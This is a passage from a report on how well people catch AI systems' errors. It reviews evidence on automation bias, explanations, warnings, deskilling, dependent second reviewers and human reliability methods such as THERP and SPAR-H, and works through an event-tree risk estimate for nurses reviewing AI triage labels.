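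A short course on AI might even do harm by turning distrust into over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn found over-reliance among people with moderate knowledge of AI, although their experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not teach anyone. Romeo and Conti conclude that poor explanations are especially likely to reinforce misplaced trust among less experienced professionals with low AI literacy. If they are right, literacy training may be most useful as preparation for other aids, such as explanations.

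In more specific training, operators practice on cases that include the system's actual errors, then learn which ones they missed. The most encouraging evidence comes from the coding study *Looks Fine to Me*, in which participants caught many more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. But Nourani and others found that seeing a system's weaknesses first can lead people to underrate it.

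If half of the practice cases contain errors, trainees will learn to expect far more errors than they will see at work, so the trainer should tell them the real rate. The errors should also come from the current version of the system, because an update can remove familiar faults and introduce new ones. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether the effect of training lasts through months of mostly correct output.

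### Explanations and highlighted evidence

Designers add explanations so that operators can see when an AI system has reasoned badly. In medical imaging, the explanation is often a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heatmaps with 457 hospital clinicians who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps did not reverse the drop.

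In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a biased model that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. A heatmap could show that such a model was responding to low bone density. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the colours lay on bone, then work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. Even then, the clinician would have learned only that the model had a bad reason for its answer, and the patient might still have had pneumonia.

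Heatmaps add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its predictions, then with both predictions and heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with predictions and to 88.5% with heatmaps added, but the gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

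Written explanations can mislead because they are persuasive. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. People over-relied less when sources were cited or when wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

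*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. The paper's main example is a maze. If an AI reports only that a path to the exit exists, the person must trust it or solve the maze. If it also highlights the path, the person can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the answer but cannot refute it, since a faulty path does not prove that no other path exists.

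The theory fits the inequality for when a check is worth making, p × L × c > k. A highlighted path reduces k, the time a check takes. In the earlier example, a five-minute check was worth only 1.2 minutes, but a highlighted passage that allowed an equally good check in one minute would make checking worthwhile. A persuasive explanation that gives the operator nothing to check does not change k, but it lowers the operator's estimate of p, the probability that the output is wrong, and so makes checking less likely.

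Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 results from earlier studies, looking for cases in which a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. All five explanations that let people verify the AI's answer met this standard. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three cases, showing people the AI's answer and a confidence score without an explanation met it too. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public when they did. Their standard is also demanding, because an explanation could prevent serious errors without making the pair more accurate than the AI alone.

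*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. People judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanations both made checking faster. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors.

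This experiment put explanations at an unfair disadvantage. Irons and colleagues instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though its output sometimes contained objections instead. A model instructed to look for faults might have helped more. But many products have the model that produced an answer explain it, which is much the same task.

Extracts can support what an answer includes without revealing what it leaves out. Irons and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who relied on retrieved passages worked faster but missed key information. They suggest providing the full source for more complex answers.

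Citations help only if someone reads them, and in the dermatology study they also led physicians to abandon more right answers. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking language model answers in food science, notes that citations can leave users with a lot to read. It also cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts) over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

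### Confidence displays and warnings

A confidence display shows the operator how likely each output is to be right. It can direct attention to the doubtful cases if the figures are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs marked "90%" are correct. The lung pathology model would have been a good candidate for such a display because its errors all fell among its least confident cases.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi, Ali and colleagues posted in June 2026, reports a trial that tested a general and a specific warning together. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate and clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw a general statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard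 medical tests and a specific warning in the form of a traffic light beside each recommendation. Those who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The colour of the light depended on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. According to the registered plan, the models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 was rating advice from its own model. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it was 100%, and orange in between.

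This is the best evidence that a warning can help physicians with realistic cases, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The same group received both warnings, so it is unclear which one worked. The score covers all six cases. If the whole benefit came from the three with errors, the gain on those was about 15 points. The published summary does not report whether the warnings also made physicians doubt good advice.

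It also does not give separate results for cases in which the light was wrong. Such cases would be more common in a hospital than in the trial, because Qazi and colleagues planted the errors, and a capable model can probably detect many planted errors. When a model makes its own mistake, it may well repeat it when rating the answer, and models from other companies may make the same mistake.

If people come to rely on a warning, they will check less when it does not appear. The overall miss rate then becomes

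miss rate = s × m₁ + (1 − s) × m₂

where s is the share of wrong outputs that trigger the warning, m₁ is the operator's miss rate on those, and m₂ is the miss rate on wrong outputs without a warning. The eye-tracking study of breast-screening readers gives a rough idea of m₂, because AI prompts on a mammogram work much like warnings. Those readers typically missed 29% of the cancers without AI and 61% when the AI was on but had not marked them.

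Suppose that operators miss only 10% of the errors they are warned about (an invented figure). A warning that catches 80% of errors then lowers the overall miss rate from 29% to about 20%, but one that catches 50% raises it to about 36%. The warning has to catch at least 63% of errors to lower the miss rate. The exact threshold is unreliable because there is little evidence for m₂, the share of errors that operators miss when the warning doesn't catch them, but a warning that fails to catch many errors can clearly be worse than none.

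False warnings cause a different problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and the light turns red for 80% of those and for 10% of the correct ones. Operators will then see 16 justified warnings and 98 false ones. Once they find that six out of seven red lights are false, they will start to ignore them. If they again miss 29% of the errors marked red, while still trusting the other colours, they will miss 35% of all errors, more than they did with no light. In the trial, half of the recommendations were wrong, so the physicians had much less reason to tire of warnings.

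### Deciding before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *VArify* lists several forms, including a delay, a required first judgement and a prompt to consider risks or alternatives. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, contrasts this approach with explanations and confidence displays, which are meant to help people understand how reliable the system is.

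According to *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. That is, people raise more objections but get no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. This can still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless override. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports a similar outcome for three interventions against over-reliance on language models. It also reports that some participants became more confident after making poor decisions about when to rely on the AI.

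The timing of the advice may matter less than this approach implies. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and others in which physicians made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Physicians using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A compulsory first judgement also takes time. At five minutes per case, 1,000 cases take 83 hours, which may cancel out the time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation could require a first judgement only for high-stakes cases or a random sample. Making these judgements keeps operators in practice, a benefit that short experiments on over-reliance do not measure.

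### Interface design

An interface can help operators decide where to spend limited time. In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the mistakes the AI was prone to make, or to focus on borderline grades. They also wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for, to contribute something meaningful, and to have contact with other reviewers.

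These are reasonable requests, but the workshops did not test whether meeting them would help people catch more errors. An interface that directs people to known weaknesses will also steer them away from new kinds of failure, so reviewers should check some outputs at random. User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an interface helps, since the redesigned interface for supervising a web agent did not lower the miss rate but made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

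Some problems need a change in the organisation. The university tutors had good reason to doubt that their comments on the AI learning assistant mattered, since the university used them to update it only once during the study. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues conclude that no interface can compensate if overseers' reports don't affect what the system does.

### Loss of skill over time

All these aids rely on operators being able to recognise an error when they look for one. Bainbridge argued that automation weakens this ability, and the best-known modern evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to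 the date. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, the rate in procedures they performed without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were therefore busier and may have seen patients with fewer adenomas. The later results with AI support this explanation, because doctors using it found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than the same doctors had before they had any AI.

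Budzyń and colleagues interpret that figure differently. They suggest that exposure to AI made the doctors worse at working without it, and that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the same exposure has already made doctors in the comparison group worse. The study cannot show which explanation is right. It found no fall in the detection of advanced adenomas, which are the more dangerous kind.

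Three months also seems too short for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues use a similar point to argue that other changes over time are unlikely to explain the result, but it also counts against their own explanation. A change in attention is more plausible. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, as if the doctors were waiting for it to mark something.

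Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian one counted procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones:

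| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But their own study could have missed a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows for a fall of about 5 points. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice over roughly two years, which could have hidden any harm from the AI.

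A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and others found that detection without AI did not decline either. But the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) reports that, in the same data, procedures without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often as those with it, and suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain the gap, but an aid that raises the total number of findings could still make the important ones easier to miss.

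In a published exchange about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their effort to other parts of the procedure. They consider this harmless as long as doctors can still cope when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. Sánchez also treats the study as an early signal that needs confirmation.

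Even a temporary effect matters if the AI can fail without warning, because doctors who would recover their old habits after a few weeks without AI may still miss adenomas on the first day of an outage. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Nobody has yet shown how much practice is enough, but the audits are useful in any case. An assessor who expects doctors to take over during an outage needs to know their current detection rate without AI, which may be lower than it was before the hospital bought the system.

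## Team design among operators and risk assessors

Adding a second reviewer is the obvious remedy when one reviewer misses too many of an AI system's errors. How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether both see the AI's answer before judging, how much time each has, who can overrule the system, and who is accountable for missed errors. Risk assessors face similar choices because they also work in teams and may start from an AI's draft.

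### Whether crews do better than individuals

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. On a computer, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 of them alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid announced most of the events that needed a response, but it missed six and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The researchers told participants that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. In each pair, the pilot made all the responses, while the co-pilot helped monitor and worked through multiplication problems.

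On average, crews and individuals missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (omission errors) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors). A second person made no significant difference to either figure. Telling participants that they must verify the instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each one, also made no significant difference. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but had no effect on omission errors.

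Those averages mean that participants missed about 31% of the unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, they would both miss only about 10%. The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected an improvement of that size, but it could have failed to detect a gain of half an event. The multiplication problems made the co-pilots weaker monitors, but second reviewers in real workplaces usually have other work too. A parallel NASA study found the same errors in crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots working alone, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped.

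In another experiment in Skitka's report, 80 students did a similar task alone, half of them with the automated aid. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and those without it missed 0.18. But students with the aid responded correctly to 83 of the 88 ordinary events, compared with 72 for those without it. The two groups tended to fail on different events, so a pair in which only one person sees the aid might catch more than a pair in which both do, though Skitka did not test such pairs.

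### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

Human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to make errors in a given task, has long dealt with checkers who repeat each other's mistakes. One established method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), from Guttmann and Swain's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1983), has five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. In the table, p is the second reviewer's miss rate when working independently. The formulas give the chance that the second reviewer misses an error the first has missed. Multiplying this by the first reviewer's miss rate gives the rate at which both miss an error.

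| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after the first has missed | Errors the pair misses if each alone misses 60% | Errors the pair misses if each alone misses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 36% | 0.25% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 37% | 0.49% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 39% | 0.93% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 48% | 2.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 60% | 5% |

Dependence between reviewers matters most when they are good. High dependence lets about ten times as many errors past the stronger pair, but only a third more past the weaker pair. An assessor who multiplies two low miss rates could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

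The precise levels deserve little confidence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas have the form

a + (1 − a) × p

where a, the degree of dependence, is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. They report that these values had no documented technical basis, and that analysts have used them unchanged for four decades although the handbook itself recommended revising them. Their own estimates, from students operating a simulated nuclear plant, range from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate comes from only one or two trials in which both actions failed, so these numbers are very rough as well. THERP also deals with control-room tasks such as pressing buttons, and it takes some extrapolation to apply it to people who review AI output.

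In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the testers' miss rate was 86% overall and 95% on the commands that the automated classifier missed. Yang and Park's formula converts these rates to a degree of dependence of about 62%, slightly above THERP's "high" level. This estimate for AI oversight is crude and depends on just six refusals.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants failed to fix the billing defect 25% of the time and the timetable defect 92% of the time, an average of 58%. If a program is equally likely to contain either defect, squaring the average gives a 34% chance that two reviewers would both miss it. The correct figure is 45%, because they would both miss the billing defect 6% of the time and the timetable defect 84% of the time. The gap would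 be smaller for most pairs of defects, which differ less than these two.

Reviewers also become less independent when they see the same AI answer. If two pathologists see an AI estimate of 60% tumour cells for a sample that contains 20%, both are likely to move their own estimates upwards. Their agreement then looks like confirmation, although much of it comes from the AI. If the second pathologist also sees that the first has approved the figure, the second has even less reason to question it.

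*Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012), written for a simplified human reliability method used for nuclear plants, attributes this kind of dependence to a shared mindset. People who misunderstand a situation keep acting on the misunderstanding until new information changes it. A different crew or a long interval does not guarantee independence, because a whole organisation can hold the same mistaken belief. If the first reviewer believed a plausible falsehood, the next may believe it too, but if the first understood the case and clicked the wrong button, that error gives no reason to expect the next reviewer to fail.

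SPAR-H has a rule that treats a second checker as at least moderately dependent and a third or fourth as at least highly dependent. Whaley and Kelly limit the rule to checkers who stand at the operator's shoulder and whose relationship with the operator matters, for example because they trust each other and don't use a form. The rule would apply to a colleague who glances at a screen and says it looks fine, but not necessarily to a radiologist who reads the original scan in another room. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a newer model of how the first failure changes the context of the next action. In AI review, one such change is an approval already on file.

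The most useful second reviewer is therefore someone who has information the first lacked, or who examines the evidence without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's verdict. An independent review takes more work because the second reviewer has to start the case from the beginning, and it loses the AI's help when the AI is right. It also conflicts with the wish for contact with other reviewers that came up in grading workshops run by Faas and colleagues. Reviewers can have that contact without losing independence if they record their judgements first.

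### Time and the power to overrule

Assigning a second reviewer without adding staff leaves less time for each review. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reviewer with ten minutes misses 40% of errors and one with five minutes misses 60%. Two reviewers with five minutes each would together miss 36% if their misses were independent, slightly fewer than one reviewer with ten minutes. They would miss 39% at moderate dependence, which is barely better than the single reviewer, and 48% at high dependence, which is worse.

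These calculations also assume that one objection is enough to stop an output. If both reviewers must object, two independent reviewers who each miss 60% of errors will let 84% through, because they stop an error only when both notice it. Requiring both to object does protect correct outputs: if each reviewer wrongly rejects 6% of them, the pair rejects about 12% when one objection is enough and 0.4% when both must object. A junior reviewer whose objections are always overruled does not raise the catch rate. An organisation can send disagreements to a third person, but it needs to decide how to handle them before it estimates the risk.

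Formal authority is also of little use if nobody expects the reviewer to exercise it. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles, and can fire automatically or wait for a person. The Army made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that its training emphasised rote drills over judgement. The Navy has several qualified sailors identify a radar track, warns them that the identification equipment may malfunction, and holds them responsible for the result.

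During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired on two coalition aircraft that the system had misclassified, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system needed human approval to fire, and an operator confirmed the wrong target. The operators could have refused, but their training, the Army's guidance and Patriot's earlier successes all encouraged them to trust the system and act quickly.

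The Navy's approach failed in a different way in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received an intelligence warning of an attack. Having several people involved did not prevent the error, perhaps because they all expected an attack, which would be an example of the shared mindset that Whaley and Kelly describe.

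These cases show how an organisation can make its operators more or less likely to defer to the machine. They can't show which approach is safer, because the incidents are few and come from different wars, and Kahn and colleagues do not report how often either system's operators correctly accepted or overruled it.

### Who answers for an error

Making someone responsible for checking may help more than the reminders that Kupfer and others tested. Le and Kunz (2026), in *When humans stop thinking*, report six experiments, with 1,370 participants, on employees who neglect to check AI output. In their summary for SERVSIG, a service research group, they identify lack of accountability for monitoring as the main cause. People who knew that nobody would check their work were more likely to accept the AI's output blindly.

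In a 1998 flight simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers reported that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case telling other pilots that they are responsible would not make them more careful.

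Adding a second reviewer may make the first more thorough, or may lead the first to relax and rely on the second to catch any mistakes. Skitka cites an experiment on the second possibility, in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. The outcome probably depends on whether anyone can trace a missed error to a particular person. According to iStart's *The silent threat of AI complacency*, Le and Kunz advise giving one named person responsibility for monitoring the AI, even when a team shares the work. They also suggest rotating the duty and reducing the number of tasks people do at once. If the duty rotates, the organisation needs to record who held it each day.

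### When risk assessors rely on AI

An AI system can draft a list of hazards or check a safety report against a standard in minutes. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) suggests that people who use such help to review nuclear safety evidence may assume that a problem the AI did not flag does not exist, or accept a wrong finding because it looks complete. Stein also describes "hypothesis narrowing", in which reviewers search less widely for other explanations once the AI has framed the likely problem.

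An assessor who starts from an AI's list of hazards can produce a less complete assessment than one who writes a list first, even if the AI finds more hazards than the assessor. In an invented example, a hospital's triage system has 20 serious hazards. An assessor working alone would find 12 of them and an AI would find 14, with 9 on both lists. If the assessor writes a list first and then adds the AI's, the assessment covers 17 hazards. If the assessor starts from the AI's list and adds nothing, it covers 14 and omits three that the assessor would have found alone, perhaps including nurses muting the system's alerts during busy shifts. The AI still seems to have helped, because 14 is more than the 12 the assessor would have found alone.

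Stein presents no new data and acknowledges that direct evidence is limited, since nuclear regulators have made little use of AI in their reviews. The evidence comes mainly from medicine, aviation and missile defence, where people often decide within seconds or minutes. A nuclear review can take months or years and involves several layers of staff and written reasons for each decision. Stein accepts that these are real protections but argues that slow reviews have their own dangers, because people may gradually stop checking a reliable tool, lose the skill to work without it, and assume that someone else has looked. This is a reasonable extrapolation. The layers of review would also protect less than they appear to if everyone started from the same AI summary.

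The evidence for hypothesis narrowing is weaker. Stein cites earlier research on complacency but none specifically on narrowing. One older study in the paper is evidence against narrowing, because computer systems suggested diagnoses that experts had not considered but later judged relevant. AI might therefore widen an assessor's search if the assessor consults it after listing their own hypotheses, and narrow the search if they consult it first.

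For findings that matter to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial view before seeing the AI's output. Stein also proposes doing some reviews without AI and testing reviewers with deliberately inserted errors. These tests would supply the missing evidence on whether reviewers become complacent as they use the tool. A detection rate that fell over two years of use would be a warning sign.

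In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to invent two accidents at a nuclear plant and analyse how the operators might fail, using a human reliability method called IDHEAS-ECA. Two specialists in the method reviewed the analysis. The accident scenarios were technically coherent, but the analysis omitted the narrative, timeline and task breakdown that the method requires. It also included terms from other methods and conclusions about the dominant failures, although no one had yet calculated a probability.

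A nuclear engineer who didn't know the method might have accepted this orderly document, but Hildebrandt and Arigi did not test that. Their experiment shows that an AI draft can contain errors that take a specialist to catch. It does not show that assessors become less careful when they use one. It was a single test of a 2025 model, and newer models may follow the method better.

### Who belongs on the assessment team

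People who understand an AI system often know little about the work it affects. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews, 2026) gives the example of a hospital whose clinicians understand medical risks but not AI, while its data scientists understand AI but have no training in risk management. Neither group could easily assess a diagnostic tool alone, because the clinicians might not realise that an update can introduce new errors, and the data scientists might not know which errors would delay treatment.

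Human factors specialists can question the assumption that a reviewer will catch errors by asking for the reviewer's measured miss rate and whether a second check is really independent. Hildebrandt and Arigi's test is modest evidence for including them on the team, since the mistakes that the two experts found concerned the method for analysing human error rather than the engineering.

Operators know about shortcuts that do not appear in any procedure, such as approving permission requests without reading them. They are less reliable at predicting their own behaviour. Stein describes pilots who said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but did so in a simulator. An assessment team should therefore ask operators what could go wrong, but use tests to estimate how often it would.

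People affected by the system may have evidence that the organisation never looked for. Alain Vizcay Osorio, the man in the Kentucky face recognition case, could show that he had not been at the bank. Someone with his experience might prompt the team to ask what happens when a match is wrong and how quickly the accused person can correct it. One case can't establish how common such errors are.

NIST also calls for interdisciplinary teams, but the evidence that their members make separate contributions is stronger than the evidence that mixed teams produce more accurate assessments. Murphy and Matthews do not test their argument. They also point out that a high risk rating can delay a product's release or require more spending, a problem that broader expertise will not solve. A team of varied specialists who all depend on the same product manager may still agree on a low rating.

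One proposed remedy is to replace general guesses about risk with 64 factors that an assessor can document. For example, the team would check whether anyone has tested the system for bias and how often biased decisions have occurred before, instead of estimating how likely one is. This makes it harder to hide an optimistic guess, but somebody still has to choose the factors and decide how much each one counts.

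Murphy and Matthews warn that the first probability estimate a team hears can anchor its later judgements. If six people read the same AI draft and the product manager's provisional rating before they meet, they lose much of the benefit of their different backgrounds. They can instead write down hazards and ratings separately, then compare them with each other's and the AI's. Stein recommends keeping a record of doubts and disagreements, but warns that this will not work if managers penalise people for raising them.

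## Turning human error into a risk estimate

After listing the hazards, an assessment team has to estimate how much risk the people in the system add or remove. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) argues that nuclear plants should assess AI with the same three questions they ask about any other risk: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. For AI-assisted safety reviews, Stein proposes a more pointed question: "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

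Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to label 10,000 referral letters as urgent or routine. A nurse approves or changes each label before the patient gets an appointment. The hospital and its figures are invented, but a real assessment would follow much the same steps.

### Listing the tasks and how they fail

The assessor starts by listing the nurse's steps: open the letter, read it and its attachments, compare them with the label, approve or change the label, and save the result. Watching the nurse work is better than copying the steps from the written procedure, because a busy nurse may approve a whole screen of labels at once.

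Each task can fail differently. The nurse may never open the letter, may miss the sentence that makes the case urgent, or may read that sentence and misjudge it. The nurse may spot the error but save the wrong version, as happened with the London patient whose record falsely said he had diabetes. The nurse may also change a correct label.

The calculation reduces these failures to a miss rate and a false override rate. The assessor should still distinguish their causes, because a nurse who never opens the letters needs more time or a reason to look, while a nurse who misjudges them needs training.

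The best source for both rates is a test with planted errors, using the hospital's own letters and staff. Published studies of similar work are the next best, and general methods for estimating human error are a last resort.

### The event tree

An event tree splits the cases at each point where more than one outcome is possible. Suppose the AI mislabels 2% of letters, and the nurse misses 60% of the wrong labels and changes 1% of the correct ones.

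| AI's label | What the nurse does | Letters | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (200) | Approves it (60%) | 120 | Wrong |
| Wrong (200) | Corrects it (40%) | 80 | Correct |
| Correct (9,800) | Approves it (99%) | 9,702 | Correct |
| Correct (9,800) | Changes it (1%) | 98 | Wrong |

With the nurse, 218 letters end up with the wrong label, compared with 200 without the nurse. The nurse wrongly overrides only 1% of the correct labels, but there are 49 correct labels for every wrong one, so these overrides add more errors than the nurse's corrections remove.

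A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

e × (1 − m) > (1 − e) × f

where e is the AI's error rate, m the miss rate and f the false override rate. The left side is the share of cases the reviewer repairs (0.8% here) and the right side is the share the reviewer spoils (0.98%). With the other figures unchanged, this nurse would have to miss fewer than 51% of the wrong labels to be of any use. A nurse who missed 40% would bring the total down to 178.

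Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. Suppose that all of the AI's errors label urgent patients as routine, while the nurse's mistakes only give routine patients urgent appointments they don't need. If delaying an urgent patient does ten times as much harm as a needless urgent appointment, the nurse reduces total harm by 35%, from 2,000 units to 1,298, despite increasing the number of errors. The nurse reduces harm as long as a delay is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a needless appointment. But needless appointments may also delay urgent patients, so the hospital should not assume that they are nearly harmless.

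The last factor is whether a wrong label leads to harm. It may not, because the family doctor may telephone, or the patient may get worse and go to the emergency department. If 5% of the urgent patients labelled as routine are seriously harmed, the tree predicts ten such cases without the nurse and six with the nurse.

### Testing the weak assumptions

None of the three rates is certain, so the assessor should change them one at a time and see whether the verdict survives.

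| Changed assumption | Errors missed | Correct labels spoiled | Total with nurse | Total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 98 | 218 | 200 |
| Miss rate 40% | 80 | 98 | 178 | 200 |
| False override rate 0.5% | 120 | 49 | 169 | 200 |
| False override rate 6% | 120 | 588 | 708 | 200 |
| AI error rate 1% | 60 | 99 | 159 | 100 |
| AI error rate 5% | 300 | 95 | 395 | 500 |

The false override rate matters most here, and it is the one organisations are least likely to have measured. The 6% figure is plausible. Participants in Yan's experiment blocked about 6% of the actions an agent needed to take, and pathologists in the lung trial ended up wrong on 6.7% of the cases where the model was right.

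The miss rate is also hard to estimate precisely. If the hospital planted 96 errors and the nurse missed 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70%. The total would then be between 198 and 238, so even a fairly large test would not be enough to show whether this nurse reduces the number of errors.

When nobody has measured the rates, an assessor can assume them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) does this in a simulation of SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where staff double-check some cases before the money goes out. The AI looks for caseworkers' mistakes, so the roles are the reverse of those at the hospital. The simulation assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could detect and that staff correct 80% of the flagged errors they check, so they fix 64% of the detectable errors if they check every flag. It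 also assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes, while checking one part of a case without flags takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of correcting the errors there.

On these assumptions, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone costs about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags. The combined approach kept its advantage when Chohlas-Wood varied the review times, the correction rates and other assumptions over a wide range. This is good evidence that the ranking of the two approaches doesn't depend on one lucky guess, but not that real staff would correct 80% of flagged errors. The main assumptions also leave out false overrides, so a reviewer can waste time on a correct payment but never make it wrong. Leaving them out of the hospital's tree would lower the estimate from 218 errors to 120.

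### SPAR-H, step by step

A hospital with no test results could use human reliability analysis. SPAR-H is a fairly simple method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator. It is a good one to follow in detail because an analyst can do the arithmetic by hand. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012) divide it into five steps in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, and assume that the analyst already knows which human failures matter.

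The analyst first decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the thinking, from interpreting information to deciding to act. Action means carrying out the decision, for example by pressing a button. The nominal error probability, for ordinary working conditions, is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. Whaley and colleagues advise analysts to include both unless they have a strong reason not to. This advice suits AI review well because approving a label looks like just a click, and an analyst who counted it only as action would start with a probability ten times too low.

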